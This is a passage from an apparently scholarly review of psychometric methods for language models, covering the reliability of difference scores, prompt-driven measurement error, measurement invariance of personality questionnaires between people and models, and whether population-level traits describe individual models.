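Noise alone doesn't explain the low reliabilities. In the first sample, the flanker effect had a smaller measurement error than the Stroop effect (15 ms against 21 ms) but a lower reliability, because people differed less in their flanker effects.

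Subtracting one condition from another contributes to the low reliability. In the first sample, response times had a reliability of 0.74 when the flanking arrows matched the target and 0.66 when they conflicted, but the difference between them had a reliability of only 0.40. Someone who is fast in one condition is usually fast in the other, and the subtraction removes that shared speed while keeping the noise from both. Suppose the scores in two conditions have equal variance, each with a reliability of 0.80, and correlate at 0.70. The reliability of the difference is (0.80 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70), or 0.33. Omitting the subtraction would raise reliability, but the score would mostly measure general speed.

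Low reliability also lowers correlations between tasks, as it does between questionnaires. If two measures each have a reliability of 0.60, a true correlation of 0.50 would appear as 0.30, and researchers would need 84 people to detect it, compared with 29 if both measures were perfectly reliable. Psychologists often treat the Stroop and flanker tasks as measures of the same self-control, but slowing on the two tasks correlated at only 0.14, or 0.25 after correction for unreliability. Hedge and colleagues stress that the tasks may still be valid for studying how attention works in people generally.

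### Whether more trials or better models solve the problem

Error variance is inversely proportional to the number of trials, so four times as many trials would raise Task A's reliability from 0.20 to 0.50, and sixteen times as many to 0.80. *A measure of reliability convergence to select and optimize cognitive tasks* used data from more than 250 people who took a battery of tasks over several days. Reliability rose with the number of trials, but some tasks may need more than one session to measure anything as stable as a trait. A reliability figure therefore applies only to a task of a particular length. *Hierarchical-Model Insights for Planning and Interpreting Individual-Difference Studies of Cognitive Abilities* instead proposes a signal-to-noise ratio that does not depend on sample sizes.

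Another solution is to redesign the task. *Calibration of cognitive tests to address the reliability paradox for decision-conflict tasks* added a manipulation that encouraged people to process the conflicting information. A flanker task and a combined task that included Stroop then gave reliable estimates of individual differences in under 100 trials each.

Other researchers blame the analysis for the poor reliability. A hierarchical model estimates trial-to-trial noise separately from the differences between people. In *On the psychometric evaluation of cognitive control tasks*, the retest reliability of a set of attention tasks seemed poor with conventional methods, but was good to excellent for almost all of them with hierarchical models.

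These results are encouraging, but the hierarchical figure estimates how well people's effects would agree across sessions if there were no trial noise. In the simplest hierarchical model, if everyone completes the same number of trials, each person's estimate moves toward the group average by the same proportion, so the ranking from a single session stays the same. Researchers could then know that people differ consistently in distractibility and still be unsure which of two people is more distractible.

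More elaborate models don't consistently improve reliability. In *Comparing the reliability of individual differences for various measurement models*, Donzallaz, Böhm and colleagues (2026) tried statistical models that described the data more accurately, as well as models based on theories of decision-making. These models improved reliability in only one of four Stroop datasets. *Enhancing the Psychometric Properties of the Iowa Gambling Task* reports a large improvement for a gambling task, but only when the researchers combined hierarchical modelling with a good account of how each person makes choices.

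### Ranking models by the size of an effect

The same formula applies to language models. Much of the argument below relies on that formula rather than on measurements, because few studies report how reliably a borrowed task ranks models.

The best evidence comes from Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBattery*, who gave 54 open-weight models text versions of 13 psychological tasks. The models' scores had reliabilities of 0.869 to 0.999 on 12 tasks and 0.515 on the other, a wagering task. But these are performance scores, such as overall accuracy, so their reliability doesn't show that the size of the Stroop effect, which is a difference between conditions, ranks models reliably. Hou and colleagues mainly avoided such differences when they analysed how the tasks relate to one another, partly because Hedge and colleagues had found them unreliable in people.

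When all models behave the same way on a task, the between-model variance is zero and the task cannot rank them. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) tested models that answered as particular real people. In one task, the best strategy was to always bet on the more likely outcome. Every model did this, compared with 30 percent of people.

An effect that every model shows can still vary in size. *Increasing Computation Resolves Conflicts in Vision Language Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 47 models that process both images and text. Conflicting information lowered accuracy on all seven kinds of task, but larger models handled it better. In Hou and colleagues' text version of the Stroop task, conflict reduced the models' accuracy from 93 to 56 percent, and people's from 98 to 93 percent. Among the nine largest models, the drop was about 4 points larger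 than in people, a difference that could be due to chance.

So models may escape the reliability paradox because they differ from one another much more than undergraduates do. But a reliable ranking of models may then be mostly a ranking by size. In Hou and colleagues' data, a single dimension accounted for 39 percent of the variation in task scores and correlated at 0.80 with the logarithm of the number of parameters, the values that a model learns in training.

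As *Qualitative Individual Differences are Useful, but Reliability Should be Assessed and Not Assumed* points out, reliability is a property of scores from a particular population, not of a task. Suppose a task has a reliability of 0.95 across models of very different sizes. In a group of similar models whose true effects have a third of the standard deviation, the same measurement error would lower the reliability to 0.68. A task that separates a tiny model from a huge one could therefore easily fail to separate two leading models, which is often the comparison people care about.

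### Repeating one prompt misses most of the error

*The Bias is in the Details* (2025) tested models for framing, anchoring (being swayed by an irrelevant number) and other biases, and found average susceptibilities from 17.8 to 57.3 percent. *Anchors in the Machine* (Valencia-Clavijo, 2025) also found that anchoring varied substantially across six open models. A wide spread can reflect error as well as true differences, so it doesn't by itself show that a test can rank models reliably.

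Researchers usually estimate measurement error by repeating the test. A person retested after three weeks can score differently because of mood, tiredness or practice. A model at temperature zero mostly gives the same answers again, so its retest reliability is close to 1 whatever the task measures. Contreras found correlations of at least 0.965 between runs of his questionnaire, but he warns that they describe how consistently models generate answers and are not comparable to human retest reliability. Lin still recommends retesting at temperature zero because rounding in the computation or an unannounced update can change the answers.

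Generalizability theory, an extension of the variance formula, separates run-to-run error from the error that comes from the choice of prompt:

reliability = V(model) / (V(model) + V(model × prompt)/p + V(run)/(p × r))

V(model) is the variance of the models' true effects, V(model × prompt) is large if different prompts favour different models, and V(run) is the variance between repeated runs. The number of prompts is p, and the number of runs per prompt is r. Suppose the three variances are 16, 36 and 1. With one prompt, the models' scores on two runs would correlate at 0.98, but the reliability of the ranking across prompts would be 0.30. A hundred runs of that prompt would raise the reliability to 0.31, while nine prompts with one run each would raise it to 0.80. Items need a similar term, because a particular question may be unusually hard for one model.

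*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) found this pattern when language models rated 120 requests written by learners of English. Repeated ratings under the same prompt and model agreed at 0.91 to 0.94, but reliability was 0.74 when the researchers counted prompts and models as sources of error. Adding runs improved reliability less than adding prompts or models. The study ranked pieces of writing, so it supports the reasoning but doesn't show how large the problem is when researchers rank models.

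*Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (2026) used a Stroop-like task in which prompts gave familiar words new meanings, and measured how strongly the old meanings interfered. The type of prompt affected average interference, which was 1.75 when the new meaning appeared in a technical document and 3.15 when it was a rule of a game. Two of the models, OLMo-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, scored 2.36 and 2.31. A change of prompt that shifted both scores equally would preserve their order, but with a gap of only 0.05, a slightly unequal shift could reverse it.

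*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) counts prompts as versions of one another only if they keep the same task, content and answer format. Averaging over such prompts reduces the error from differences between them, but does not remove the effect of a fixed choice such as the temperature or scoring method.

### Large differences that come from the format

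Models can also differ consistently for reasons unrelated to the construct, and high reliability would not rule this out. In Hou and colleagues' wagering task, models judged whether strings of letters followed a hidden grammar, then placed a low or high bet on each answer. The bets were meant to measure how well a model knows when it is right, but 37 of the 54 models always bet the same amount. Gemma 3 27B classified 87 percent of the strings correctly and always bet low. When the researchers labelled the bets A and B and then swapped the labels, 30 of 51 models chose the same letter at least 90 percent of the time, so the models' bets mostly reflected a preference for a label.

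Off-topic replies cause a similar problem. *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision Language Models* (2026) gave models 10 images in which the word and ink colour matched and 90 in which they conflicted. Two models, GIT and LLaVA, got some of the matching images wrong because they wrote something irrelevant. If a model goes off topic more often on conflicting images, a simple accuracy score will make it look distractible.

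Cohen and Kincaid (2026), in *A Two-Stage Statistical Framework for Evaluating Associative Interference in Large Language Models*, separated failures to give a usable answer from sorting errors in a version of the Implicit Association Test. In this test, respondents sort words into paired categories, such as "male and career" and "female and family", and then sort them again with the pairings switched. They estimated that each model gave a usable answer over 98 percent of the time. Among these answers, switching the gender and career pairings reduced correct sorting by 8.6 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4, 1.7 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.4 for GPT-5.

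Refusals can't explain those differences, but the ranking is uncertain. With 80 words per condition, 8.6 points is about seven extra mistakes, and the 95 percent interval for Claude runs from 2.6 to 17.3. Cohen and Kincaid also did not test other wordings of the prompt.

### When one model plays many people

Some researchers have one model play many participants, so the simulated people need to differ from one another as real people do. Qiu, Brisebois and Sun (2025), in *Can LLMs Simulate Human Behavioral Variability?*, tested whether they do, using a task in which people have a minute to name words beginning with F. For each of 106 real participants, they gave 34 models the person's age, education and number of correct answers, and asked the models to respond as that person.

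The real participants produced 476 different words. The most varied model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, produced 226 across its 106 simulated people, and Claude 4 Sonnet produced only 74. Using a randomly chosen model for each simulated person did not raise variety to the human level, probably because the models' vocabularies overlapped heavily.

Many of the models did match individual participants closely on the number of words, the usual score on this task, but that number was in the prompt. A model that followed the instruction would rank the simulated people in the same order as the real people, even if it produced the same few words for all of them.

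## Whether a questionnaire measures the same thing in people and in models

A simulated person can match a real person's score on a task while giving different answers, and a questionnaire score can hide similar differences. Suppose a model scores 4.2 for agreeableness and the average person scores 3.7. The higher score means the model is more agreeable only if agreeableness affects answers in the same way for both. This assumption is called measurement invariance, and psychologists test it when they use a questionnaire in a new country, language or age group.

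### What invariance requires

The standard definition comes from the psychometrician William Meredith. Sühr and colleagues restate it in *Position*, in essence, as

F(X | ξ, g) = F(X | ξ)

As before, X is the answer and ξ is the trait level; g is the respondent's group and F is the distribution of answers. A person and a model that are equally anxious should have the same probability of choosing any given option, but the two groups can still differ in average anxiety.

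Researchers usually test invariance in stages, using the equation for a single item, X = α + λξ + ε. Each level in the table adds a requirement to those above it.

| Level | What must be the same in both groups | What researchers can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items group together | Whether the same broad traits appear |
| Metric | The loadings, λ | How strongly the trait is related to other variables |
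| Scalar | The intercepts, α | Average scores |
| Strict | The variance of the noise, ε | How widely scores vary |

Suppose an item has a loading of 0.8 in both groups, but an intercept of 3.0 in people and 3.6 in models. A person and a model that both have a trait level of 1 would have expected answers of 3.8 and 4.4. If every item had this shift, a researcher who scored the model with the human equation would estimate its trait level as 1.75 instead of 1. A model with a trait level of 0.5 would average 4.0, so it would appear to have more of the trait than the person, who would average 3.8. Comparisons between two models would still be valid if both had the higher intercept.

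The size of the error depends on how many items are faulty. If only one item in ten had the higher intercept, the average score would shift by 0.06, which would rarely matter. Psychologists therefore often accept partial invariance, in which most but not all items work the same way across groups.

Comparing a model's average score with a human average requires scalar invariance. Lin adds that ordered response options, such as 1 to 5, usually require threshold invariance, meaning that respondents in both groups move from one option to the next at the same trait levels.

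### How researchers judge whether a structure fits

The main tool is confirmatory factor analysis. Researchers specify in advance which items belong to which factor, estimate the items' loadings on their assigned factors, and set all other loadings to zero. They then check how well this factor model reproduces the observed correlations between items. The comparative fit index (CFI) is the share of a baseline model's misfit that the factor model removes, where the baseline assumes that no items are related. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) measures the remaining misfit relative to the number of constraints the factor model places on the data, and 0 is a perfect fit. By a common convention, a factor model fits well if its CFI is at least 0.95 and its RMSEA is at most 0.06.

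To test invariance, researchers fit the same structure to both groups at once. They force the loadings to be equal, then the intercepts, and see whether the fit gets noticeably worse. This makes sense only if the structure fits each group reasonably well, and most studies of language models have gone no further than checking that.

### Two tests on earlier models

Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, gave the 60-item Big Five Inventory-2 to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. To get varied answers, they had each model play 100 personas described in a few short statements such as "I love to hike". In human samples, the items form five clear blocks, one for each trait. They did not form these blocks in any model's answers, whether the researchers asked each item in a new conversation or all 60 in one.

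They also ran confirmatory analyses. The ranges below cover the two ways of presenting the items.

| Respondents | CFI, one trait at a time | CFI, all five traits | RMSEA, all five traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.07 |
| GPT-4 | 0.74–0.78 | 0.53–0.58 | 0.12 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.51–0.74 | 0.24–0.36 | 0.10–0.13 |
| Llama 2 | 0.47–0.49 | 0.29–0.32 | 0.20–0.39 |

The human figures for all five traits come from a different questionnaire, the IPIP Big Five Markers, so that comparison is rough. When the researchers modelled one trait at a time, GPT-4's answers fitted almost as well as people's. The gap widened when they divided each trait into three narrower parts, which gave a CFI of 0.90 for people and 0.50 to 0.55 for GPT-4. GPT-4's CFI should not have fallen that far if the three parts could correlate freely, because the three-part model would then include the single-trait model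 as a special case and should fit at least about as well. The researchers may have fitted a more restrictive three-part model to the language models' answers than the one used for people.

When the Big Five Inventory-2's developers added a factor for acquiescence, the human data met or came close to the usual cut-offs for model fit. With the same addition, none of the language models' data produced a solution. Cronbach's alpha was at least 0.90 for GPT-4 and 0.87 for people, so it did not reveal this difference.

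*Cognitive Phantoms in LLMs Through the Lens of Latent Variables* (Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg, 2024) collected its own human data and compared 365 people from a representative British sample with about 400 sets of answers from each of three models: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo. The models had no personas, and their answers varied only because the researchers sampled at different temperatures. The people and the models completed the HEXACO-60, which has ten items for each of six personality traits, and the Dark Side of Humanity Scale, which has 42 items on psychopathy, sadism and entitlement.

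Factor analysis of GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers to the HEXACO-60 gave correlations between factors greater than 1, which is impossible. The analysis of GPT-4's answers did not converge. GPT-4 Turbo gave the same answer to some items every time, which ruled out factor analysis. When the researchers derived the factors from the data, people's answers formed mostly sensible groups. In GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, the first factor consisted almost entirely of reverse-keyed items, so the direction of the wording seems to have affected the models' answers more than the content did.

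The answers GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 gave to the dark-trait items failed a preliminary check of whether the items shared enough variation to form factors. A researcher who looked only at total scores would have missed this and drawn alarming conclusions, because GPT-3.5 Turbo scored higher than people on sadistic cruelty and "entitlement rage". Its scores on the dark traits also rose with its scores for honesty and humility, with correlations of about 0.41, whereas the correlations in people were negative (−0.33 to −0.57). GPT-4 could have passed a check based on these correlations, because its own were also negative (−0.22 to −0.24), even though its items did not form the traits in question.

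Peereboom and colleagues conclude that the questionnaires do not measure similar traits in these models, and that the models may not have such traits. The first conclusion is better supported than the second, because repeated runs of one model differ mostly by chance. If one person took the HEXACO-60 400 times, their answers would probably not produce six factors either.

### People's answers also fit poorly

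In Peereboom and colleagues' human sample, the six-factor model had a CFI of 0.75, which means it removed three-quarters of the baseline model's misfit. The conventional threshold is 0.95. The fit was no better for people in the 2023 comparison. The human data would not have qualified for an invariance test under the rule that a structure must first fit each group.

Personality questionnaires often fail tests of measurement invariance across human groups. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2025) list several examples in *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality*. In one, the comparative fit index (CFI) for extraversion and openness was generally below 0.90 across countries. Another, with data from 12 East Asian and northern European countries, found that full invariance was hard to achieve, although partial adjustments allowed useful comparisons. A third found only configural invariance across cultural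 groups for the NEO-FFI, a widely used Big Five questionnaire. Hussey and Hughes similarly found that only one of 26 common scales passed all their tests.

Part of the reason is that the standard model is unrealistically strict. With 60 items and five factors there are 300 possible loadings, and the model sets 240 of them to exactly zero. But an item such as "I enjoy leading a group" probably reflects some conscientiousness as well as extraversion. Each small loading wrongly set to zero worsens the fit, even if the five traits summarize the answers well.

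Contreras's questionnaire, whose items describe things that models do, has the same problem. Its five factors had a CFI of only 0.53 in a strict confirmatory analysis and 0.65 when items could load on several factors. Yet the factors were almost identical in two halves of the data, although this alone is limited evidence because both halves came from the same 25 models. Leaving out each developer's models in turn was a better check, and at least 90 percent of the items stayed with their original factor. A low CFI therefore does not show that answers lack structure, in models or in people.

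The standard inherits its weakness from human testing, and a study that fails a model for a CFI of 0.75 should fail people too. The two groups are still not equivalent, because the questionnaire failed to transfer to several of the models. Their answers gave impossible estimates or none, while people's answers fitted the expected structure imperfectly but still formed recognisable traits.

### Tests on newer models

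The models in those two studies are long out of date. Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026), in *Personality Without Persons?*, tested 244 models from 49 families. They first examined the content of five Big Five inventories and found that the original items did not suit language models, but that items adapted for models could. They then gave the best inventory to all the models, and four of the five traits collapsed into one, with correlations of at least 0.92, which means they shared about 85 percent or more of their variation.

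Only 3 percent of the total variation in scores came from differences between models, so the inventory barely distinguished them. Zierahn and colleagues also compared models before and after instruction training, and their results suggest that this training moves scores toward socially desirable traits. A shared tendency to give desirable answers could explain why the traits merged. Plisiecki and colleagues' results are consistent with this explanation. The single dimension they found across 45 questionnaires had an absolute correlation above 0.50 with 32 of the scores, including those for empathy, mindfulness and personality.

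Models that imitate particular people do better. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* tested four newer models, including DeepSeek V4-Flash and Qwen 3.5 Plus. Each model received information about real survey participants and answered the 44-item Big Five Inventory as each of them. The researchers treated items as points in a network, linked by their correlations, and checked whether the items formed the same clusters in people and models. Gemma 4 31B reproduced the expected five clusters whatever information it received, and the other three did so at least once.

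In every comparison with people, more than half of the items had significantly different loadings. The models' loadings were often stronger, meaning that an item tended to be more closely tied to the rest of its trait in the imitations than in the people they imitated. Results for the 60-item NEO-FFI were better, with fewer than half of the items differing significantly. But the human answers to the NEO-FFI did not form five clean clusters either, and they came from a much smaller sample (702 people, compared with 2,058 in the other test's dataset). A smaller sample makes real differences harder to detect, so the better result may not mean a closer match.

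Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė planned an invariance test for their 37 models, which played Lithuanian employees, but dropped it because the confirmatory analysis did not converge reliably with so few respondents. They compared factors using Tucker's φ instead, which is the cosine similarity between two sets of loadings. A value of 0.95 or more conventionally means that two factors are equivalent, but φ can be high by accident. For example, loadings of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 in people and 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 in a model give a φ of 0.96, even though the order is reversed. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė therefore shuffled the items many times to see how much similarity chance would produce. On a questionnaire about engagement at work, 10 of the 37 models did no better than chance.

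*Fingerprinting LLMs through Survey Item Factor Correlation* (Münker, 2025), a study of humour styles, likewise concluded that models represent psychological constructs in fundamentally different ways from people. Newer evidence is more mixed. Models answering as themselves still do not produce the human traits, whereas models given detailed information about a person can reproduce the groupings of items but not their factor loadings.

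### Whether invariance is too much to ask

Bai and colleagues think these tests are the wrong ones to use, because confirmatory factor analysis examines finer detail than they need. They argue that since even human populations often fail invariance tests, simulated people will fail them for a long time, and the failures will not show whether simulations are improving. They prefer to check whether average traits change with age in a simulated population as they do in a real one, and they report a closer match when the personas are more detailed.

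That is a reasonable way to track progress, but it can't replace an invariance test when comparing scores. If every simulated person's answers were 0.6 points too high, the curve of agreeableness by age would have the right shape but be too high throughout. Bai and colleagues' argument also concerns simulated people, and they say explicitly that they are not studying the personality of the models.

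The political scientist Christian Welzel and his colleagues make a broader argument about international surveys. When a country's average is close to the end of a rating scale, the answers have little room to vary, which can change how items correlate even if people everywhere understand them in the same way. In that case, a failed invariance test is poor evidence of a difference in meaning. They also think a failed test matters little if national scores relate to other variables as expected. The lack of variation is clearly a problem with some models. GPT-4 Turbo chose "not at all like me" for every item on sadistic cruelty in all 401 runs, so correlations between those items could not be calculated.

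*Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* makes a similar argument about simulated people, whose answers vary less than those of real people. Suppose a model pulls every answer halfway toward 3, the midpoint of the scale. An item with a human average of 3.6 then averages 3.3, while one with an average of 3.0 stays the same. The items still correlate as they do in people, but their intercepts no longer match, so the model fails at the scalar level. A researcher interested only in correlations could ignore that failure, but not one who wants to say that a model is more anxious than people, because the compression has changed the averages.

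Welzel's alternative standard allows a questionnaire to fail an invariance test if its scores predict what they should. This standard is also hard for models to meet, because their self-descriptions barely predicted their behaviour in the studies by Han and colleagues and by Contreras.

Another response is to give up fixed answer options. Lin sees promise in "generative psychometrics", a method from Ye and colleagues that infers values from text a person or model writes freely, which avoids the habit of ticking "agree". Ye and colleagues recovered much of the structure in Shalom Schwartz's theory of human values, in which compatible values such as power and achievement lie close together and conflicting ones such as power and benevolence lie far apart. However, the method uses a language model to judge which values a text expresses. That model was probably trained on text about Schwartz's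 theory, so it could be the source of some of the structure.

Ordinary questionnaires have also produced favourable results. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Personality test shows how AI chatbots mimic human traits* (2025) describes a study of 18 models as the first scientifically validated personality test for chatbots. That study relied on models with assigned personas. In *AI Psychometrics*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave four older models 13 items about the usefulness of Amazon's product recommendations, their ease of use, and the respondent's intention to buy again. The models generally passed the usual checks. Items for the same construct correlated, different constructs stayed distinct, and the constructs predicted one another as they do in people. Only Llama 2 fell short, on the first of these checks.

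Li and colleagues' method of obtaining varied answers weakens this result. They gave each simulated respondent a random answer to a randomly chosen first question, and the model then answered the remaining questions with all the earlier answers in its context. A model that keeps its answers consistent will turn a random 7 into a series of high answers. All 13 items are also positively worded, so it would be hard to tell a real opinion from consistency or a habit of agreeing. Consistency alone would tend to merge the three constructs, but the models kept them separate. The wording could explain this separation, since all four ease-of-use items begin with "It is easy to".

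### How similar wording can produce a human-like structure

A model could reproduce the human factor structure perfectly and still lack the traits. For example, a simple program could sort items by their wording into a group about parties and a group about tidiness. For each simulated respondent, it would pick a separate random level for each group, then add some noise to each answer. Factor analysis of 400 such respondents would produce two clean factors and a high CFI, even though the program is neither sociable nor tidy. If the program's settings matched the loadings, intercepts and noise in human data, it would also pass every level of the invariance test.

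Invariance is therefore necessary for comparing scores, but it can't establish what the factor is. The test checks whether α, λ and the noise are the same across groups, and the same values can have different causes. Differences in sociability might produce the correlations among the party items in people, while a language model might produce them because it has learned which sentences tend to be true of the same person.

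Real questionnaires are similarly vulnerable, since Arnulf reports that their wording alone can predict patterns in people's answers. Liu (2026), in *What are we really measuring?*, argues that a good questionnaire should resist this kind of imitation. If a language model can reproduce 80 percent or more of the variation in answers, he suspects that the questionnaire measures familiarity with language. He offers the figure as a rule of thumb and uses the argument to promote his own theory of measurement.

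Liu's standard seems too harsh for people. "I feel tired" and "I feel worn out" mean similar things, so tired people should agree with both. The wording can predict that the two items will go together, but not which people are tired. Psychologists can check that separately, for example by recording how long people slept. Liu accepts that similar wording alone does not make a questionnaire invalid, and he is concerned about questionnaires that predict little else. His example is the AAQ-II, a questionnaire about avoiding unpleasant feelings, which correlates highly with other self-reports of distress but only modestly with avoidant behaviour.

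Studies of language models inherit the problem of weak links between questionnaire answers and behaviour, and the problem is worse for models because they learn from text. Finding the same correlations between items in people and models would be better evidence of a shared trait if they included some that the items' wording does not predict. Researchers could look for pairs of items that mean quite different things but that the same people tend to endorse, and check whether models endorse them together too. They would need new items and unpublished human data, since a model's training text may describe the correlations in a familiar questionnaire.

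## Traits describe differences between people: what they can say about a single model

The Big Five summarise how people differ from one another. People who agree more than average with one item about parties tend to agree more with other items about parties. But one person's answers need not rise and fall together in the same way from day to day. In *The New Person-Specific Paradigm in Psychology* (2009), Molenaar and Campbell factor-analysed Big Five questionnaires that individuals had completed repeatedly. *Person, Population, Mechanism* (Lundh, 2023) reports that they found two, three or four factors depending on the person, and that the items grouped differently too. So even if a model's extraversion score shows how it compares with other models, it may not describe anything about how that model works.

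### When a pattern across people also holds within a person

Peter Molenaar borrowed the term "ergodic" from thermodynamics to describe a process in which variation across people at one moment has the same statistical structure as variation within one person over time. Hamaker and Schuurman (2025), in *Ergodicity in psychology*, give two conditions for this, stationarity and homogeneity. Stationarity means that a person's averages, variances and correlations do not change over time. A student learning calculus violates it if she becomes less frustrated as she improves. Homogeneity means that these statistics are the same for everyone. Personality traits violate homogeneity almost by definition, since they are lasting differences in people's average levels.

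Typing is the standard example. These numbers are invented:

| | Unhurried | Hurrying |
|---|---|---|
| Novice | 30 words a minute, 4 errors | 40 words a minute, 6 errors |
| Expert | 80 words a minute, 1 error | 90 words a minute, 3 errors |

The faster typist makes fewer errors because more skilled typists are both faster and more accurate, but each typist makes more errors when hurrying. The overall covariance of speed and errors is −32.5, which is the sum of the covariance of the typists' averages (−37.5) and the average covariance within typists (+5). An employer who wants fewer errors should therefore hire the faster typist but not tell her to type faster.

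In *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (2003), Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden applied similar reasoning to unobserved attributes such as a person's true level of extraversion. They accepted that differences in extraversion may cause differences between people's answers. But the standard measurement model does not show that extraversion causes anything within one person, and researchers who want to claim that it does must model the process within that person. For example, a theory of general intelligence can explain why scores on test items correlate across people without explaining why John got one item right.

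Weinberger argued that a latent variable cannot be a cause unless it acts within individuals. Borsboom responded in *What is causal about individual differences?* (2015) that Weinberger had spelled out the strong assumptions behind latent variable models. If Weinberger is right, calling extraversion a cause requires evidence about individuals, which correlations across people do not provide.

### How much individuals depart from the group

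*Lack of group-to-individual generalizability is a threat to human subjects research* (Fisher, Medaglia and Jeronimus, 2018) compared variation between people with variation within a person over time in six existing datasets from the United States and the Netherlands. In one dataset, 43 people with anxiety or depression and 35 healthy people rated their feelings four times a day for 30 days. Depressed mood and worry correlated at 0.71 across people but at 0.40 on average within a person, and the individual correlations ranged from −0.11 to 0.89. For fear and avoidance of activities, the correlation was 0.46 across people and 0.23 within a person.

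The gap was small in three other datasets, where the correlation between positive and negative mood differed by at most 0.08 between the two levels. Combining patients with healthy people probably also raised the correlation between depressed mood and worry across people, because patients tend to score higher on both.

Fisher and colleagues emphasise that correlations varied two to four times as much among individuals as among groups. This comparison is less informative than it sounds, because the groups were repeated snapshots of largely the same people. The spread among individuals is better evidence, because the correlation between depressed mood and worry had a standard deviation of 0.22 across people, and chance alone would produce only about 0.07 with roughly 130 ratings per person. People therefore seem to differ in how closely their worry follows their mood.

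Adolf and Fried, in *Ergodicity is sufficient but not necessary for group-to-individual generalizability*, reply that researchers can often generalise after accounting for the relevant differences between people. In the typing example, each typist makes two more errors when typing ten words a minute faster. Once we subtract each typist's averages, the same rule describes both.

Findings about groups can also inform theories about individuals. Borsboom and Haslbeck (2024), in *Integrating Intra- and Interindividual Phenomena in Psychological Theories*, point out that evidence for smoking causing cancer came largely from differences between people. A trait can also be useful for prediction even if it describes no inner mechanism. A university could use conscientiousness scores to predict which applicants will get good grades without knowing what makes any of them study. Similarly, an agreeableness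 score could help a company choose between two chatbots if it predicted their behaviour. To say that agreeableness makes one of them give in to users, researchers would need to study that chatbot's internal workings or how it behaves under different conditions.

### What counts as one respondent

Comparing a person with others requires a population, and in studies of people it is usually clear who belongs to it. Researchers who study models have used three substitutes for that population.

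| Respondents | What varies | Assumption | What the results can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many models | Training and design | Each model is a separate, comparable case | How a model differs from the others tested |
| Many runs of one model | Random choices of words | Each run is a separate respondent | How consistently the model answers a prompt |
| One model with many personas | Descriptions in the prompt | Personas differ from one another as people do | How the model portrays different people |

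Peereboom and colleagues treated repeated runs of one model as a population. Romero, Fitz and Nakatsuma (2024), in *Do GPT Language Models Suffer From Split Personality Disorder?*, did the same with GPT-3, collecting 695 sets of answers to a ten-item Big Five questionnaire in nine languages. Extraversion and agreeableness correlated at 0.71 in Chinese and −0.33 in Korean. They concluded that the model had no consistent core personality, though they also questioned whether the runs were independent observations. The gap between the two correlations could partly reflect the small samples, with only 28 runs in Chinese and 29 in Korean, and differences between the translations.

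Correlations across runs are hard to interpret even in large samples. If a model answers each item in a new conversation under the same prompt, its answers to different items are independent random draws. Their expected correlation is zero for any model, so there are no underlying correlations for factor analysis to explain. If the model answers all the items in one conversation, a correlation may only show that it stays consistent with its earlier answers. Repeated runs still give a good estimate of a model's average answer, because an unchanged model draws its answers from the same distribution each time it gets the same prompt. It therefore meets the stationarity condition much better than a person does.

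Meyer and colleagues treated each model as one respondent, which is closer to how psychologists study people. But models often share training data or a developer, so they are not independent in the way that randomly chosen people are. There is also no obvious population of models to sample. A model might be unusually agreeable among ten open-weight models but average among commercial ones.

### Finding what is distinctive about a model

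*Machine individuality* combines many models with repeated runs. Ten open-weight models rated over 100,000 words on 14 scales, such as how masculine or feminine a word is, and gave each rating five times. The analysis of these 74.9 million ratings splits each one into five parts:

rating = overall average + word effect + model effect + (model × word) effect + noise

Suppose the models on average rate "surgeon" 4.5 on a scale from 1 (very feminine) to 7 (very masculine), and one model usually rates words 0.2 higher than the others. If it rates "surgeon" 5.0 on average over many runs, the remaining 0.3 is its idiosyncrasy for that word.

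Idiosyncrasy accounted for 16.9 percent of the variation on average. It was largest for gender and smallest for how positive or negative a word is. The word effect, which is common to all the models, accounted for 32.1 percent. Kriegmair and Wulff call this shared part "trait", although in personality research a trait is something that differs between respondents.

The researchers also tested whether a model's idiosyncrasies on 13 of the scales predicted its idiosyncrasies on the 14th. The model's own idiosyncrasies explained 1.74 to 3.43 times as much variation as another model's did. This is good evidence that models have distinctive patterns of judgement. But each pattern is defined relative to the other nine models, and each scale used only one wording of the instructions. A different wording might change which words a model rates unusually, and five runs of the same prompt can't rule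 that out.

### Testing a model through the people it portrays

*Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues, 2023) is the most thorough attempt to validate a human personality test on models. It used personas to test 18 models, including GPT-4o in a later version of the paper.

The researchers combined 50 short self-descriptions, with lines such as "I like to remodel homes", with five ways of introducing an item and five ways of presenting the answer options, which made 1,250 prompts per item. Each model rated 419 items under every prompt, one at a time. The items came from a 300-item Big Five questionnaire, the 44-item Big Five Inventory and 11 tests of related attributes such as aggression and creativity. For each item, the researchers recorded the answer option that the model gave the highest probability.

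Large models with instruction training did well. For GPT-4o, scores for the same trait on the two Big Five questionnaires correlated at 0.90 on average. Correlations between different traits averaged about 0.42 in absolute value, so the traits overlapped but were still distinguishable. Scores also correlated with other tests much as they do in people. In Flan-PaLM 540B, an instruction-tuned Google model, conscientiousness correlated at 0.74 with valuing achievement. Models without instruction training did badly. The three untuned Llama 2 models had average correlations near zero between the two questionnaires.

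Serapio-García and colleagues then added adjectives such as "talkative" or "silent" to the prompts, with qualifiers such as "extremely", to set a trait at one of nine levels. Moving from the lowest to the highest level raised Flan-PaLM 540B's median scores by an average of 3.67 out of a possible 4 points. Four models also wrote social media posts under the same prompts, and a text-analysis tool rated the personality expressed in the posts. Questionnaire scores correlated with these ratings at 0.67 on average, compared with 0.38 in earlier research on people.

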